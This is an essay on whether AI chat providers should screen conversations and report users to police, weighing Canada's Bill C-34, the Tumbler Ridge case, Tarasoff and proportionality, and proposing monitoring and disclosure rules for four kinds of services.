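Outsiders know little about how often OpenAI contacts the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026. These are requests from authorities, so they don't show how often OpenAI reported a user on its own initiative. Bill C-34 would require the company to publish that number.

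### The case for confidentiality first

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes requiring AI companies to report users. Geist (2026) argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that a chat is much closer to a private message than to a social media post, because normally only the user and the provider see it. To find dangerous users, a provider would have to analyse everyone's conversations. An earlier Canadian proposal for rapid reporting to the police drew criticism because it gave companies a reason to report too much.

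The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, thinks even Bill C-34 goes too far. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, it argues that unclear duties and large fines will push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an "AI privilege", which would protect conversations with an AI much as the law protects those with a doctor or lawyer. This would help people like Bradley Heppner, whose exchanges with Claude were open to prosecutors. But it would mainly restrict what courts and governments could demand, and a provider could still screen conversations. Altman has also accepted exceptions for threats to life. Canada has such an exception even for lawyers' privilege, where *Smith v. Jones* (1999) allowed disclosure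 when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group.

Tumbler Ridge is the most difficult case for this position. OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the account, so a referral would have reduced one person's privacy somewhat further and might have saved eight lives. Geist's side can reply that this comparison relies on hindsight. Suppose reviewers saw 1,000 similar accounts that summer, and only one belonged to a future killer. A rule that caught her would also have sent the police to 999 other people. If there were only ten such accounts, the case for reporting all of them would be strong. OpenAI could probably estimate the number from its own records, which would do much to settle this part of the dispute.

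### The case for a duty to detect and warn

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed Bill C-34 but noted that it does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, as she had wanted (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). The province has also sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)). Bereaved parents are suing too, and a California court has brought several mental-health cases against the company into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*.

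The best argument for a legal duty to report is that potential victims have no say in the company's decision. The students in Tumbler Ridge had not accepted ChatGPT's terms or agreed to bear the risk of a high reporting threshold. Each company currently sets its own standard. A law could set the same minimum for every provider and let a court examine whether a company had met it.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks a law requiring AI firms to report online threats is possible but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)). Most flags are false, so the police would spend much of their time visiting harmless people. Some people in distress would also stop writing about it.

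Supporters of a duty to warn can answer that it need only cover cases in which a trained person has read the conversation and found a serious threat. Such a duty would not require companies to search more conversations than they do now. But if the law punished only companies that found a threat and kept quiet, a company could protect itself by not looking. American law on child abuse images already creates this incentive. To remove it, lawmakers would have to require detection as well, and Geist's objection to monitoring everyone would then apply.

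### The case for limited monitoring

Christakis's proposed "Sealed Mode" is a middle position that would allow a little human review of sensitive chats under strict limits. Under this approach, software can check everything, but people should read only the most serious cases and disclose even fewer. This should preserve most of the safety benefit, because a few cases involve most of the danger.

The obvious objection is that OpenAI already had something like this system in June 2025, and it failed to stop the attack. People who worry more about surveillance object instead that a company can easily widen a system once it has built one. OpenAI relaxed its reporting criteria without any change in the law, and it could relax them again.

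The reply to both is to make the threshold public and have someone outside the company check how it is applied. A regulator could examine a sample of decisions each year, including decisions not to refer. It could tell the company to lower the threshold if reviewers had dismissed serious threats, or to raise it if most referrals turned out to be harmless. Limited monitoring is the most convincing of the three positions if it includes this kind of check, since otherwise people have only the company's promise that it will keep to the limits.

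### Three ways to weigh the two

Courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a right. They ask whether a measure can achieve its purpose, whether a milder one would work about as well, and whether its harm is excessive compared with its benefit. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) applies similar ideas to the Canadian bill, explaining, for example, that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. Canada's constitutional rights generally do not bind private companies, but companies can ask the same questions, and European privacy law already requires some of them to do so.

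The main advantage of this test is the order of its steps. If a company can't show that storing text catches attackers, it fails the first step, and nobody needs to argue about how much privacy is worth. The last step is much less helpful, because the test provides no way to decide how many private messages strangers may read to save one life.

Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. Privacy suffers when a change in any of these breaks the norms. The grieving user tells a counselling app about her despair, in confidence, to get help. If she takes an overdose and the app tells a paramedic, the recipient changes but the purpose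 does not, whereas telling her employer would change both.

Under the theory, a practice can be objectionable even if it does little measurable harm. For example, training a classifier on a user's flagged message may never hurt her, but it uses the message on terms she did not accept.

Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because people have not agreed on what kind of setting it is. Geist compares it to a search engine, an email and a text message. Someone else might compare it to a diary, or to a shop assistant who hears a customer describe a murder plan. These comparisons lead to different answers about confidentiality. Nissenbaum judges new practices by whether they serve the purposes of the setting, but those purposes vary among ChatGPT users, who may want anything from a recipe to a confidant.

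The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. In 1969, a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and the student killed her two months later.

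The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning that person, calling the police or taking some other step. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the majority wrote. Lawmakers and courts in many other states later adopted some version of the rule, and some states allow a warning without requiring it.

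### Where the comparison with therapists fails

A rule that leads a therapist to call the police once in a career could produce hundreds of thousands of reports a year from one AI company. A therapist might see 30 patients a week, while ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If OpenAI reported one in 100,000 of them, police forces around the world would receive 8,000 reports a week.

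A company's reviewer is also more likely to be wrong than a therapist. Therapists find it difficult to predict violence, as psychiatrists' organisations told the court in *Tarasoff*, but they can at least ask the patient what he meant and see him again. A reviewer usually has only the text and must guess whether a violent scene is from a novel. Because prediction is difficult, the court required therapists to use only the care that a reasonable member of their profession would take. Chat reviewers have no comparable professional standard.

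A chatbot provider also has no clinical relationship with its users. A therapist is trained and licensed, owes the patient a duty of care and usually explains the limits of confidentiality at the start. Besides giving a warning, she can change the treatment or arrange a hospital stay. A chatbot provider can change the model's answers, show a helpline, or ban or report the user, but it can't treat her. However, if ChatGPT helped the attacker plan, OpenAI's product contributed to the danger, and in that respect OpenAI may have a greater responsibility than a therapist who only listens.

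The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted *Tarasoff* duties at different times and found in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn were associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and other differences between the states could explain part of the increase. But it is a good reason to test whether a reporting duty saves lives rather than assume it does.

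### Applying proportionality to four services

The table gives the arrangement that seems most proportionate for each of four services. The time limits are judgements, and a provider with good evidence could justify different ones. Separate rules would still apply to images that may show child sexual abuse.

| Service | Where screening runs | What is kept | Who reads the text | What triggers disclosure |
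|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling app | On the phone for suicide risk; on the app's own server for threats to others | A count of helpline notices; flagged threats for up to 30 days | A trained reviewer, for threats; for suicide risk, only someone the user agrees to | A credible threat to another person's life, or an emergency that the user agreed to in advance |
| Bank using a frontier model | On the provider's servers | Text for 30 days, in the bank's storage and under its key; alert labels at the provider | The bank's security staff | A severe alert that the bank leaves unanswered |
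| Teenager's companion chatbot | On the operator's own servers | A short safety summary; flagged text for up to 30 days | Reviewers trained in child welfare, but not parents | Acute danger to the teenager or someone else |
| General consumer chatbot | On the provider's servers | Cleared flags for no time; confirmed threats for a year | A small trained team, after two classifiers agree | A credible threat of serious violence; for suicide risk, an alert to a contact the user chose |

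#### The counselling app

For suicide risk, showing a helpline notice on the user's phone is less intrusive than using an outside service, so the app should use the service only if it finds many more people in danger. Having staff read every flagged conversation would probably be excessive, since most flags are false alarms.

The check for threats to others has to stay on the app's server, where the user can't switch it off. Its threshold should be high. For example, a widower who writes that he could kill the surgeon who operated on his wife is usually expressing anger. A reviewer should read enough of the conversation to judge whether the widower means it, and the app's operator should call the police only if he seems to.

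The hardest case is a user who has taken an overdose and never agreed to emergency alerts. Before the first message, the app should ask every user whether they agree to these alerts and clearly explain the possible consequences of refusing. It should then respect the answer, although someone may die as a result.

#### The bank

A bank's prompts are usually less intimate than a counselling client's, and a thief with a stolen key could do a great deal of damage using a very capable model. Both points make it easier to justify keeping 30 days of text, as long as the bank holds it and the provider sees only a category and a severity. For weaker models, zero data retention should be enough. If the bank could catch nearly as many attackers using running scores and traffic patterns alone, it should stop keeping the text for this purpose.

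If the bank's security team does not answer a severe alert within three days, the provider should suspend the affected account and ask for an explanation. This could interrupt legitimate work, but without a deadline, a criminal who had taken over the bank's alert account could ignore the warnings. The bank should also tell its employees about the monitoring and should not use the stored prompts to judge how hard they work.

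#### The teenager's companion chatbot

If only the teenager sees a helpline notice, they may be left alone with a serious problem, so the case for involving an adult is stronger here. The operator should therefore run the classifier on its own servers, which already receive the messages.

The service also needs some memory to detect that a teenager is becoming more desperate, but this doesn't require keeping every message. ChatGPT uses short safety summaries of earlier conversations. In tests reported by OpenAI, they improved the safety of its default model's responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. An operator should delete old summaries regularly, or one misunderstanding could affect how the chatbot treats a teenager for months.

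In most cases of acute danger, a reviewer should tell a parent that the teenager needs help, without passing on what she wrote. The details can expose other private information, as when school monitoring alerts in Vancouver and Durham revealed some students' sexuality or gender identity. Sometimes the parent is the source of the danger, and DLA Piper raises the same concern about the Canadian bill's age checks, asking what happens to children whose home is not safe. If the conversation suggests abuse, the reviewer should contact a child-protection service instead. If the teenager's life is in immediate danger and nobody responds, the operator should call emergency services. It should also call the police if she seems about to seriously hurt someone else.

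#### The general consumer chatbot

This is the most difficult of the four, because people use the same service for recipes, confessions and, very occasionally, plans for murder. The provider has to run the screening on its own servers, but it can limit what its staff read by sending them a conversation only when one classifier flags it and a second, more accurate one agrees.

If a reviewer clears a conversation, the provider should immediately delete its review copy. It should keep conversations confirmed as threats for about a year. A shorter limit would be more private, but it would prevent the provider from rechecking old cases when it learns that its threshold was too high. OpenAI, for example, loosened its criteria after it had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

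An AI company should report a credible threat of serious violence to the police even if the user has not named a victim or a date. A reviewer should first look for signs that the conversation is fiction, research or a passing outburst, and a second reviewer should agree before the company reports it. The company should tell the police how uncertain it is, and should later ask what they found so that it can learn over time how many of its reports were justified.

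For suicide risk, OpenAI's current approach of alerting a contact the user has chosen is better than routinely calling the police. An armed officer at the door can frighten someone in crisis, and fear of a police visit could stop people from asking for help. But OpenAI should invite every adult user to name a contact, since the feature will protect few people if most never notice it.

### Which judgements turn on facts?

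Better evidence could change several of these arrangements. Other parts would remain in dispute even if everyone agreed on the evidence.

| Service | A fact that could change the arrangement | A value judgement that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling app | How many people in danger the phone's classifier misses | Whether an adult may refuse to be rescued |
| Bank | How many attacks only stored text can reveal | How much confidentiality clients should give up to protect strangers |
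| Teenager's companion | How often an alert to a parent helps, and how often it makes things worse | How much privacy from her parents a 15-year-old deserves |
| Consumer chatbot | How many reported users were really dangerous | How many innocent people the police may visit to stop one attack |

Suppose the counselling app had people read every message that its weaker classifier flagged, about 1.9 million a year. Researchers could in principle find out how many lives this saved. If it saved none, the reading would fail the first step of the proportionality test, regardless of how much anyone valued privacy. If it saved ten, reviewers would have read about 190,000 messages for each life saved, nearly all of them from people in no danger.

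Some people would readily accept that. Others would object that the app had no right to show strangers what thousands of grieving people had written in confidence, even to save those ten. Asking the users could help, because the privacy lost is mostly theirs and the reading is meant to protect them. This would not work for threats against others, because the potential victims may never have used the app. That is a good reason for legislators, rather than each company, to set the threshold for reporting threats to the police.
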